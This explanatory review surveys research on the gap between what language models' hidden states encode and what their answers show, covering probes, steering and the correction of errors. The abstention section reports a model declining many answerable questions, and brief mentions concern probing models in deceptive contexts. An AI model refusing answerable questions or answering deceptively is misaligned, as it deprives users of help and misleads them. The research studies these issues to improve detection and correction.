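# The gap between what language models represent and what they output, and whether understanding it allows correction

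## How a model can hold information that its answer does not show

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It computes many intermediate numbers between receiving a question and answering it, and anyone who has the model's files can record them. Since 2022, several research groups have trained simple classifiers on these recordings, and the classifiers often recover the right answer when the model outputs a wrong one. Papers on the subject describe a gap between what a model "knows" and what it "says", using both words as shorthand. The experiments compare how well a classifier can recover a fact from the intermediate numbers with how often the model's output gets that fact right.

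Researchers disagree about how large this gap is when measured fairly. They also disagree about whether finding the right answer inside a model makes it possible to correct the output. The second question matters to AI safety because much of the case for studying the inner workings of models assumes that understanding an error helps to fix it. Nearly all the experiments use open-weight models, whose weights are public, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 are closed, and results from small open models may not carry over to them.

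### From a question to a chosen token

Suppose a user types "Are cats mammals? Answer YES or NO." The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The split differs between models; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The list at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state.

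A layer makes two additions to the hidden state. Its attention block brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, never from later ones, so the last position in the question can gather up both "cats" and "mammals". Its feed-forward block then processes what has accumulated at that position alone. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update as a sum:

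new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream is a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer can remove something from it only by adding the opposite, so information that enters early tends to stay, whether or not it is relevant to the question.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which holds one list of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding selects the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model then appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

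When a model answers a YES/NO question, its choice between the two words depends on the difference between their logits, called the logit margin. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) expresses this margin as *m* = *u* · *h*, where *h* is the final hidden state after normalisation and *u* is the difference between the two tokens' unembedding weights. If the model must choose one of the two words, a positive *m* gives YES and a negative *m* gives NO. In Qwen 2.5 7B, *h* contains 3,584 numbers, but the answer shows only the sign of *m*.

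Information can be lost at both points. The part of *h* at right angles to *u* has no effect on *m*, even if a classifier could detect it clearly. The margin can also carry the answer without changing the output. If *m* is 3 whenever the right answer is YES and 1 whenever it is NO, the margin separates the questions perfectly, but the model always outputs YES because both values are positive. A model with 0.6 billion parameters came close to this in the logic task of Villuri and colleagues. Its margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well, but they were all positive, so it answered YES to all 1,200 questions. Villuri and colleagues distinguish this misplaced threshold from cases where the model computes a verdict that the margin does not reflect and cases where it never computes one.

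Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information about an image remains at each stage of a model's processing. They gave an image to models that process both pictures and text, and asked for a one-word reply on whether a certain object was in it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier on the best hidden state recovered the object's colour with an accuracy of 0.85. A classifier on only the two highest logits, those for "Yes" and "No", reached 0.14, close to the 0.12 expected from guessing among eight colours. With a few dozen of the highest logits, accuracy rose to 0.84, so information missing from the answer may still be present in output scores other than the two that decide it. Most of this loss is harmless, since one word cannot give an object's colour, size and material, but it causes an error when the lost information includes the correct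 answer.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) describes three further ways that longer answers go wrong. First, a model cannot revise earlier tokens as it generates a sentence. Few true endings remain after "Pluto is the smallest", and GPT-4 completed the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Second, probability may be split among many correct phrasings, leaving a single incorrect one as the most likely. Third, sampling sometimes picks an unlikely, false word. In each case, the hidden states at the end of the sentence could still indicate that it is false.

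### Reading and changing hidden states

The most common tool for reading hidden states is the linear probe. A researcher collects hidden states *h* from examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fits a list of weights *w* so that the weighted sum *w* · *h* is high for one label and low for the other. If the probe also works on examples that were not used to fit it, the property is decodable. How well a probe works depends on the layer and the token position. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that probes for errors work best at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, and less well at the end of the reply, where researchers had usually probed before.

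A high score does not establish what a probe has detected. If a model answers every training example correctly, "the correct answer" and "what the model is about to output" are the same label, and the probe may have learned to detect either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends training truth probes on both truthful and deceptive contexts, when researchers have labelled examples of both, so that the two labels differ on some examples.

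A difference-of-means direction is simpler still. The researcher averages the hidden states of one group of examples and subtracts the average of another. A new example's position along this direction can be used to detect which group it belongs to, and adding the direction to a hidden state pushes the model from the second group towards the first. Basu and colleagues computed one from medical emergencies that a model had caught and others that it had missed.

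A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained without labels to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Basu and colleagues used a set of 16,384 features. People can interpret many of the features by looking at the texts that activate them. Researchers can also change a hidden state by setting a feature to a chosen value and converting the result back into a hidden state.

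The logit lens applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from a middle layer and lists the tokens that score highest. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third when applied at layer 20 to the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The list gives only a partial view, because later layers may replace the top token, and the information they depend on may never appear as a top token.

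All these methods can show that information is present. To learn whether it affects the output, a researcher has to change something and run the model again. Activation patching does this by copying a hidden state from one run into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher copies one hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Paris", that hidden state was enough, in that context, to change the answer.

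Steering instead adds a vector to the hidden state, so *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *v* is usually a fixed direction and α sets the strength. Researchers use these terms loosely. Basu and colleagues, for example, call their procedure activation patching, but it adds a difference-of-means direction and so is steering by this definition. Concept erasure removes from the hidden state the directions that carry a property, to see what the model does without them.

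### Measuring the two gaps

Most studies score a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0. For example, if a probe scores two positive cases at 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative cases at 0.5 and 0.1, there are four pairs of one positive and one negative. The probe orders three pairs correctly and gets the fourth wrong, because 0.4 is below 0.5, so its AUROC is 0.75.

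That calculation needs no threshold. Accuracy, the share of all cases with the right label, does need one, and so does sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the classifier catches. With the same four scores:

| Threshold for "positive" | Sensitivity | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.05 | 100% | 50% | 0.75 |
| above 0.3 | 100% | 75% | 0.75 |
| above 0.6 | 50% | 75% | 0.75 |
| above 0.95 | 0% | 50% | 0.75 |

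Subtracting sensitivity from AUROC here gives a "gap" of anywhere from −25 to +75 points, depending only on the threshold. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Of the 400 medical messages in the study by Basu and colleagues, 256 were harmless, so a program that labels every message harmless scores 64% accuracy while missing every emergency.

The same study reports a gap of 53 percentage points between the probe's AUROC (98.2%) and the model's sensitivity (45%). It is fairer to compare AUROC for both. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of harmless cases that the model does not flag). The model's specificity was 84%, so its answers have an AUROC of about 65%, and the gap falls to about 33 points. That gap is still large, but it compares the probe's graded score with a yes-or-no answer. Comparing the probe with the model's own logit margin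 would be better, since both are graded.

That example shows the representation-output gap, which is how far a model's answers fall short of what a probe can decode from its hidden states. It is also called the knowledge-action or knowledge-prediction gap. The detection-correction gap, also called the classification-correction or detection-intervention gap, is a separate measure of how far the ability to fix errors by acting on hidden states falls short of the ability to detect them from those states.

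The gap between what a model represents and what it outputs can be wide while the gap between detecting errors and correcting them is narrow, or the reverse. A misplaced threshold produces a wide representation-output gap that one adjustment to the output scores may close. In other cases, a probe may flag almost every wrong answer while no change to the hidden states corrects them. This is partly because detecting an error reveals the right answer only when there are two options. If NO is wrong, YES is right. But when a probe marks Azaria and Mitchell's example "Tiztoutine is located in the republic of Niger" as false, it does not produce "Morocco".

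Judging an attempt at correction requires counting both the wrong answers it made right (corrections) and the right answers it made wrong (disruptions). An intervention with ten of each leaves the model no more accurate than before.

### Origins in 2022 and 2023

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's answers in its hidden states without using labels for which answers were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes each yes-no question twice, once with "Yes" attached and once with "No", and records a hidden state for each version. It subtracts the average of each group so that the words "Yes" and "No" do not dominate. It then looks for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true and minimises [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)². The first term penalises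 probabilities that do not add up to one, and the second penalises setting both to one half. Over ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers with a balanced threshold and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The experiment that came closest to testing for hidden knowledge put wrongly answered questions before the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while contrast-consistent search stayed above 82%. However, a footnote reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. Later critics, whose objection *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) takes up, argued that the most prominent consistent feature in the hidden states need not be knowledge.

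Azaria and Mitchell tested whether a classifier trained to recognize true statements on some topics would work on another. They assembled 6,084 statements labeled true or false on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, then trained a small neural network on a language model's hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples, gave at most 56%. The classifier did less well on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, where the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.76 but only 64% accuracy. Tuning the threshold on some of these sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. Although the paper's title refers to lying, the classifier was separating true sentences from false ones, and no model in the experiment was lying in the ordinary sense.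 *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) later tried the same kind of classifier on altered versions of statements and concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

### The inference under test

Both papers were about detection. Azaria and Mitchell proposed that a system could mark a suspect sentence or delete it and generate another, neither of which changes the hidden states. In 2023 Li and colleagues instead pushed hidden states along directions associated with truthfulness while a model was answering. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, found that a model's final hidden state shifts more after a correct answer than after a made-up one, and proposed using directions derived from these shifts to reduce made-up answers. The general premise, as Basu and colleagues put it, is that with an understanding of what a model represents,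 "we can identify when it errs and intervene to correct those errors". In their view, the same premise underlies regulations such as the European Union's AI Act, which calls for users of high-risk systems to be able to notice malfunctions.

Spelled out, the inference has three steps:

1. A property, such as the correctness of an answer, is decodable from the model's hidden states.
2. So the model has that property available when it produces its output.
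3. So acting on the decoded direction will correct the output.

Probing experiments test whether information can be decoded from a model's hidden states, and how much their results show depends on the controls. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several. One is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it still scores well, it is memorising examples. For the gap between answers and hidden states, the most informative controls don't need access to the model's internals, such as a classifier trained on the text alone or the model's own logit margin.

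Decoding information from a model's hidden states does not show that the model can use it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes still learned to predict the property from those models' hidden states. To find out whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers need to intervene on the model, by concept erasure or activation patching, and see whether its answers change.

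Even when the model uses a property, steering along the probe's direction may not change the answer. Let *g* be the direction in which the logit margin rises fastest at the chosen layer. Adding the steering vector α*v* to the hidden state changes the probe's score by exactly α(*w* · *v*), where *w* is the probe's weight vector, but it changes the margin by roughly α(*g* · *v*). Training the probe does not require *w* to align with *g*, so steering can change the probe's reading from "wrong" to "right" without changing the answer. If *g* varies little from one question to the next, a fixed vector also shifts all the margins by a similar amount, which will correct some answers and make others wrong, much as moving a decision threshold would. Steering trials therefore have to count the answers that become wrong as well as those that are corrected. They also have to run a random vector of the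 same length as a control, because a large enough push in any direction will change some answers.

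## Factual questions: ranking answers from inside and from outside

Factual questions suit a comparison between hidden states and output, because a researcher can score the same list of candidate answers twice, once from the hidden states and once from the model's output probabilities. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of this kind. It builds on the work of Orgad and colleagues, who used probes to judge answers one at a time.

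### Judging one answer at a time

Orgad and colleagues had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets. They graded the answers and trained linear probes to predict the grades. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral 7B Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything. It reached 0.85 at the tokens of the answer itself and 0.71 at the final token of the reply.

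At the end of the question, the model hasn't answered yet, so a probe there can only detect how likely the model is to get the question right. Some of the signal at the answer tokens may be of the same kind, in which case it would show that the question is hard, regardless of which answer the model gave.

The probe's lead over the model's own output scores varied considerably between models. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75, ten points below the probe. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was four points. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, the lowest token probability in the answer matched the probe at 0.82.

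The probes also transferred poorly. When Orgad and colleagues tested them on datasets the probes had not been trained on, most scored above 0.5, but the logit score did about as well without any training. Earlier papers had taken scores above 0.5 as evidence of a general representation of truth. The probes kept some advantage over the logit score only between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports the same pattern. Most pairs of probes in that study had weight vectors pointing in quite different directions, and a probe worked on a new task only when its direction was close to that of the new task's own probe.

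*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has stored, including false associations. In its experiments, which corrupted hidden states layer by layer, wrong answers based on a strong association with the question's subject depended on the same components as right answers. One of Orgad and colleagues' results fits this reading. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers. The probes were much better at identifying questions on which a model gave many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90) than questions on which it kept repeating one wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

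Even so, the probes could sometimes distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral 7B Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, but the probe gave the highest score to "Blaenavon", the right answer. Across all the trivia questions, choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 30 gave 71% accuracy, against 67% for the most frequent answer and 63% for greedy decoding. Almost all the improvement came from questions that the model usually got wrong. When one wrong answer dominated but the right one appeared at least once, accuracy rose from 11% to 53%.

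The method also replaced some right answers with wrong ones. On trivia questions that the base Mistral model usually got right, greedy decoding was correct 98% of the time and the probe's choice 91%. Over all questions, the probe did slightly worse than greedy decoding (62% against 63%). Orgad and colleagues offer the method as a diagnostic, not as a way to reduce errors.

### Knowledge as correct ranking

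Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe judging answers one at a time may succeed by detecting uncertainty. They therefore compare only answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty is the same for every candidate and cannot help the probe.

Their definition starts from a question *q*, a set of correct answers (which may include several phrasings of one name) and a set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function *S* gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to *S*, is

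*K*(*q*; *S*) = correct–wrong pairs in which *S* scores the correct answer higher ÷ all correct–wrong pairs

This is an AUROC within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. A stricter measure, *K*\*, is 1 if the scoring function orders every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the scores are these invented ones:

| Candidate | Model's probability | Probe's score |
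|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Pairing the correct answer with each of the three wrong ones gives three pairs. The model's probabilities place Canberra above Melbourne and Perth but below Sydney, so *K* is 2/3 and *K*\* is 0. The probe orders all three pairs correctly, so both measures are 1. The gap in *K* is 33 percentage points, a relative gap of 50%. If the two values of *K* were 1/3 and 2/3, the gap would still be 33 points, but the relative gap would be 100%.

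A scoring function is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it also uses intermediate computations such as hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if there is an internal function *T* for which

average *K* with *T* > highest average *K* with any external function + Δ

where Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences. One internal function is enough to meet the condition, but it has to beat every possible external function. No experiment can try them all, so any finding of hidden knowledge stands only until someone devises a better external score.

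Gekhman and colleagues tried three scores based on the model's output probabilities. The simplest is the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. The second corrects that product for the answer's length. The third, called P(True), is the probability of the reply that stands for "correct" when the model is shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct.

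Their internal function is a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. They trained it on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. This keeps the probe from learning to separate questions the model can answer from those it cannot. The comparison is still somewhat uneven, because the probe was trained on labelled questions and the external scores were not. A classifier trained on the same questions to combine several output scores would have been a stronger baseline.

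### Results for three models

The test questions ask who made a product, who wrote a book, whom a person married, or which record label represents an artist. Gekhman and colleagues chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question has only one correct answer. They put about 1,700 questions to the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question in addition to the greedy answer. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers. Its grading was over 99% accurate when compared with the researchers' own grading of 1,080 answers. On 64% of questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidates by hand.

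The probe ranked answers better than every external score in all twelve combinations of model and relation. P(True) was always the best external score, and the average relative gap between it and the probe was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) accounts for most of the difference between the models, because Llama was good at checking proposed answers. Asking a model whether a proposed answer is correct can therefore recover much of the knowledge missing from its answers, without access to its hidden states.

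It is hard to tell from the relative gaps how good either ranking was. The paper plots the values of *K* but labels its charts with percentage differences. *K* cannot exceed 1, so a 57% gap on any one relation means the best external score for that relation was at most 0.64, compared with about 0.5 for random ranking.

The design also puts the model's plain probability at a disadvantage. The model generated the wrong candidates itself, so a right answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples will nearly always have a lower probability than most of them. P(True) doesn't have this disadvantage, so it is the more informative comparison.

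One of the paper's examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The two correct and four wrong candidates form eight correct-wrong pairs. The model's probability scored the correct answer higher in three of them, P(True) in five and the probe in all eight. But the probe's highest score was only 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so as a yes-or-no classifier with a threshold of 0.5 it would have rejected all six candidates.

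### Right answers that the model never generated

On 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For some of these, amounting to 9% of all questions, the probe still scored the hand-added reference answer above every wrong candidate. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only those where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

If a model produces an answer with probability *p* on each attempt, it will miss that answer in all 1,000 attempts with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% when *p* is 0.003, so an answer that never appears is very likely to have less than a 0.3% chance per attempt. Luck is a poor explanation for the probe's success on these questions. The spouse questions, for example, averaged more than 200 candidates each, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

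A more serious worry is that the probe may have partly learned to recognise the style of names in the reference database. The right answers in its training data were all exact matches to those names, whereas the wrong ones were random samples from the model. The hand-added answers are also names from the database, so such a probe would favour them whether or not the model had stored the fact. Classifiers that see only the text, or only another model's hidden states, can test for this kind of shortcut. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that a model's own states kept an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where models disagreed.

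If the result holds, it shows that the probe ranks the right answer higher than the model's own scores do, given a list that contains it. The experiment gives no reason to think that the model could produce the answer unaided, and the 1,000 failed attempts at these questions are evidence that it could not with this prompt. Ranking also gets harder as the list grows, so a right answer that ranks above 200 wrong names might not rank above 200,000.

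### Choosing an answer with the probe

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to correct the output, by sampling 1,000 answers and returning the one it scored highest. This leaves the hidden states alone, so it avoids the difficulties of steering. The percentage of questions answered correctly was:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
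| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Sample the probe scores highest | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Same, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Any correct sample counts | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe's reported 12% gain over greedy decoding is relative, equal to 2.5 percentage points. Choosing the most probable sample achieves 1.1 of those points. The comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest external score in the ranking test, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 1.4 points requires hidden states.

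Gemma had the widest relative gap in *K* but gained least from selection, only half a point over its most probable sample. Llama had the narrowest gap but gained most over greedy decoding. *K* averages over all pairs of candidates, whereas selection depends only on which candidate ranks first, so a probe can greatly improve the ranking without changing the top answer.

Adding the reference answer to the list raised average accuracy by 8.3 points, to 32.0%. This gain is the paper's "additional 40%", again relative to greedy decoding. Selection alone cannot produce this gain because it can only return an answer that was sampled. The probe could instead score every possible candidate, but for the question of whom someone married, that would mean scoring about eight billion people, with a great many chances for a wrong one to score highest.

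A larger loss, which better sampling would not fix, occurs when the probe ranks a wrong answer above a correct one that was sampled. At least one sample was correct on 44.3% of questions, but the probe's choice was correct on only 23.7%, so this happened on about a fifth of all questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed some of these correct answers, in which case its hidden states would contain nothing the probe could use to identify them.

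### Does the knowledge survive a change of wording?

The definition of *K* averages over every phrasing of a question, because knowledge of a fact should not depend on how the question is worded. The experiment used one phrasing per question to save computation, so it cannot show whether the hidden knowledge would persist under other phrasings. Other studies reach conflicting conclusions about this.

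*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports the most pessimistic results. Its experiments added typos to true and false statements, rearranged the word order, or translated the statements into French and Spanish, and then trained new probes on the altered text. Retraining rules out the explanation that the information was intact but the old probe could not detect it. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AUROC started at 0.96 or higher on the original simple statements and fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. It fell faster for P(True) than for the probes. Separability also declined about as fast on questions that the model had answered correctly, so a correct answer did not guarantee a robust representation. Negating the statements, however, did almost no harm. Many of the alterations, such as using the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, are artificial and rare in what users write.

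*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an even larger drop on paraphrased questions, with the AUROC of a fixed direction falling from nearly 1.0 to between 0.52 and 0.59. The drop is hard to attribute to wording alone, because the researchers had trained the models to answer incorrectly and the paraphrased questions were also new to the probe.

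Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, directly measured how far hidden states move when a question is asked differently. They varied the phrasing, format, surrounding context and language of 4,411 facts and maths problems, and tested 16 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Most of the movement was common to all questions of a kind, as if translating the questions shifted every fact in the same direction. They subtracted this shared movement and divided the rest by the typical distance between two different facts of the same type to get a ratio, *d*. Their stability score is 1/(1 + *d*), so a score of 0.5 means that the remaining movement was as large as the typical distance between two facts. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.407 on factual questions, which corresponds to a *d* of roughly 1.5.

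Stability was somewhat related to whether answers stayed correct. Among questions that the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly in their original form, those with more stable hidden states stayed correct 83.8% of the time under changes not used to calculate the stability score, compared with 66.3% for the less stable ones. Larger models were not reliably more stable. From the 14- to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1%, but average stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

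Shi and colleagues also copied hidden states from the original question into the altered one. In the last quarter of the layers, this produced the target answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the state came from a different fact of the same type. Around the middle of the network, the two rates were nearly equal, at 38% and 36%. The late states clearly affect the output, but the model has largely settled on its answer by that depth. The copying may therefore transfer a finished answer, and it provides little evidence about knowledge that the model holds but does not express.

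Methods that don't use probes are also sensitive to wording. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) compared popular methods for identifying questions a model lacks the knowledge to answer, and found that their results changed with the prompt and often contradicted one another.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' answers. They compared questions that closely followed the source text with natural rewordings, and none of 104 statistical tests found a significant difference. The disagreement with *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* may be smaller than it looks, because an ordinary rewording is a much milder change than a translation or a sentence full of typos.

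Reversing the question had a larger effect. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, but 74% when the question reversed that order, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. With multiple-choice options, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues found with P(True) that models could often recognise an answer they were unlikely to generate.

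### Recalling more by computing longer

Calderon and colleagues propose that much of what looks like hidden knowledge is ordinary knowledge that the model recalls only in the right context. They count a fact as stored if the model can complete it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and as known if the model can answer four separate questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first. When they reasoned first, failures fell to 11 or 12%.

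*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) weakens one conclusion of *Inside-Out*, that answers missing from 1,000 samples reveal a fundamental limit on what models can generate. It tests two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3 32B on the same four relations and a set of harder questions, with reasoning switched on and off in each model and up to 100 answers drawn per question. With reasoning on, the models produced correct answers to more questions at every number of samples, and in some cases to nearly twice as many.

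Part of the benefit did not depend on the reasoning's content. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the four relations still rose from 45.7% to 55.4% when its reasoning was replaced with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. A short list of related facts taken from the reasoning, excluding statements that gave away the answer, recovered most of the improvement even with reasoning switched off.

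Both studies looked only at answers, so it remains unknown whether reasoning recovers the particular facts that a probe would have ranked first. But reasoning has a clear advantage over selection as a way of correcting errors, since it can produce an answer that was not on the list. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught models to reason in ways that improved their recall. The extra text can also mislead the model. In *Thinking to Recall*, reasoning that contained a made-up fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

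## Causal reasoning, abstention and other tasks: how large the gap is

On factual questions, probes rank candidate answers somewhat better than a model's own scores do. Studies of other tasks report much larger gaps, often of 30 to 50 percentage points. Basu and colleagues' 53-point gap on medical messages is among the largest. Gaps on multiple-choice questions range from almost nothing on tests of knowledge to 29 points on a test of bias. A wide gap can mean that the model fails to use information in its hidden states, or that the probe's task was easier than the model's. In several of these studies, the probe and the model answered different questions.

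### Causal questions that contradict common sense

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a gap of about 50 points between the accuracy of a linear probe and the accuracy of the models' own answers. They used 80 questions from CLadder, a benchmark of short stories that each end in a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. These stories contradict common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer, and the right answer is the one that follows from the story. Nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the paper's text counts eight) answered between 35.0% and 52.5% of the questions correctly. The probe, applied to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, scored at least 96.9% for every model.

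Ding and Zhang trained the probe only on stories that agree with common sense, then tested it on stories that all contradict common sense. The probe therefore could not have learned to score well by reading the commonsense answer and reversing it. A probe that read the commonsense answer would have been right throughout training but wrong on nearly all the test questions. Training on the contradictory stories and testing on the ordinary ones worked equally well, with 97.5% accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B.

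The cross-validation is also mostly sound. Each question is always in the same fold as its paired version, which swaps cause and effect. But the training and test sets share 13 of 31 types of cause and effect. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how it chose the best layer, one of which uses the test questions. This matters little because the probe scored at least 91.9% at two layers fixed in advance.

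The probe and the model are hard to compare mainly because the probe's labels record whether a question is the original or the swapped version, not whether the answer is Yes or No. Recognising an original does not reveal its answer, since Yes is correct for 38 of the 80 originals. The published scores also imply different test sets. An accuracy of 99.4% is impossible on 80 questions but matches 159 correct answers out of 160, so the probe's score covers both versions and the model's score covers only the originals.

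A probe might tell the versions apart from their wording, for instance from whether the question names the two events in the same order as the story. The random-label control cannot detect this, because it gives both versions the same label. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is "partly confounded with question format". When they trained probes on one phrasing and tested them on another, the probes averaged only 67.2% and some did no better than chance, which also suggests that the probes rely on wording.

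The paper's claim therefore rests on a separate set of control questions, 24 of each of six kinds, which require telling a direct cause from a common cause or a mere correlation. For both Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B, the probe and the model's own answers were right on every question, so these better-controlled questions show no gap.

The wrong answers do not seem to come from falling back on common sense either. A model that did this would do well on the ordinary stories and badly on the contradictory ones, but Qwen2.5 7B scored 53.7% on the ordinary stories and 50.0% on the contradictory ones. Qwen2.5 1.5B and DeepSeek 7B answered Yes to all 80 questions. A misplaced threshold of the kind Villuri and colleagues describe could explain this, but the paper does not report whether the models' logit margins ranked the questions correctly.

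### Declining questions that have no answer

One experiment put the 3,369 questions of the SelfAware dataset to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. About 1,030 of them have no definite answer, for example because they are subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A probe separated these from the answerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 97.4%, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

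Those two figures are on different scales. The model also declined 27.4% of the answerable questions, so using its refusals to classify questions as answerable or unanswerable gives a balanced accuracy of 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing. On a common scale, the gap is 49 points. But the model's score is hard to interpret, because declining a trivia question is sensible when the model lacks the fact, and discussing a matter of opinion can be a reasonable reply. A 3-billion-parameter model classified each reply as a refusal or not, and a person checked only 15 of these classifications.

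The probe's task may also have been easy. The answerable questions came from existing trivia datasets and the unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so the probe could have separated them by style. A classifier trained on the text alone would have tested this, but the experiment did not include one.

Another result suggests that the probe was not detecting the model's uncertainty. The experiment measured how far each question lay along a difference-of-means direction from unanswerable to answerable questions. Unanswerable questions that the model answered lay further towards the unanswerable end (−1.82 on average) than those it declined (−1.47). If the direction tracked uncertainty, and uncertainty led to refusals, the order should have been the opposite. The experiment did not test whether steering hidden states along this direction would produce more refusals.

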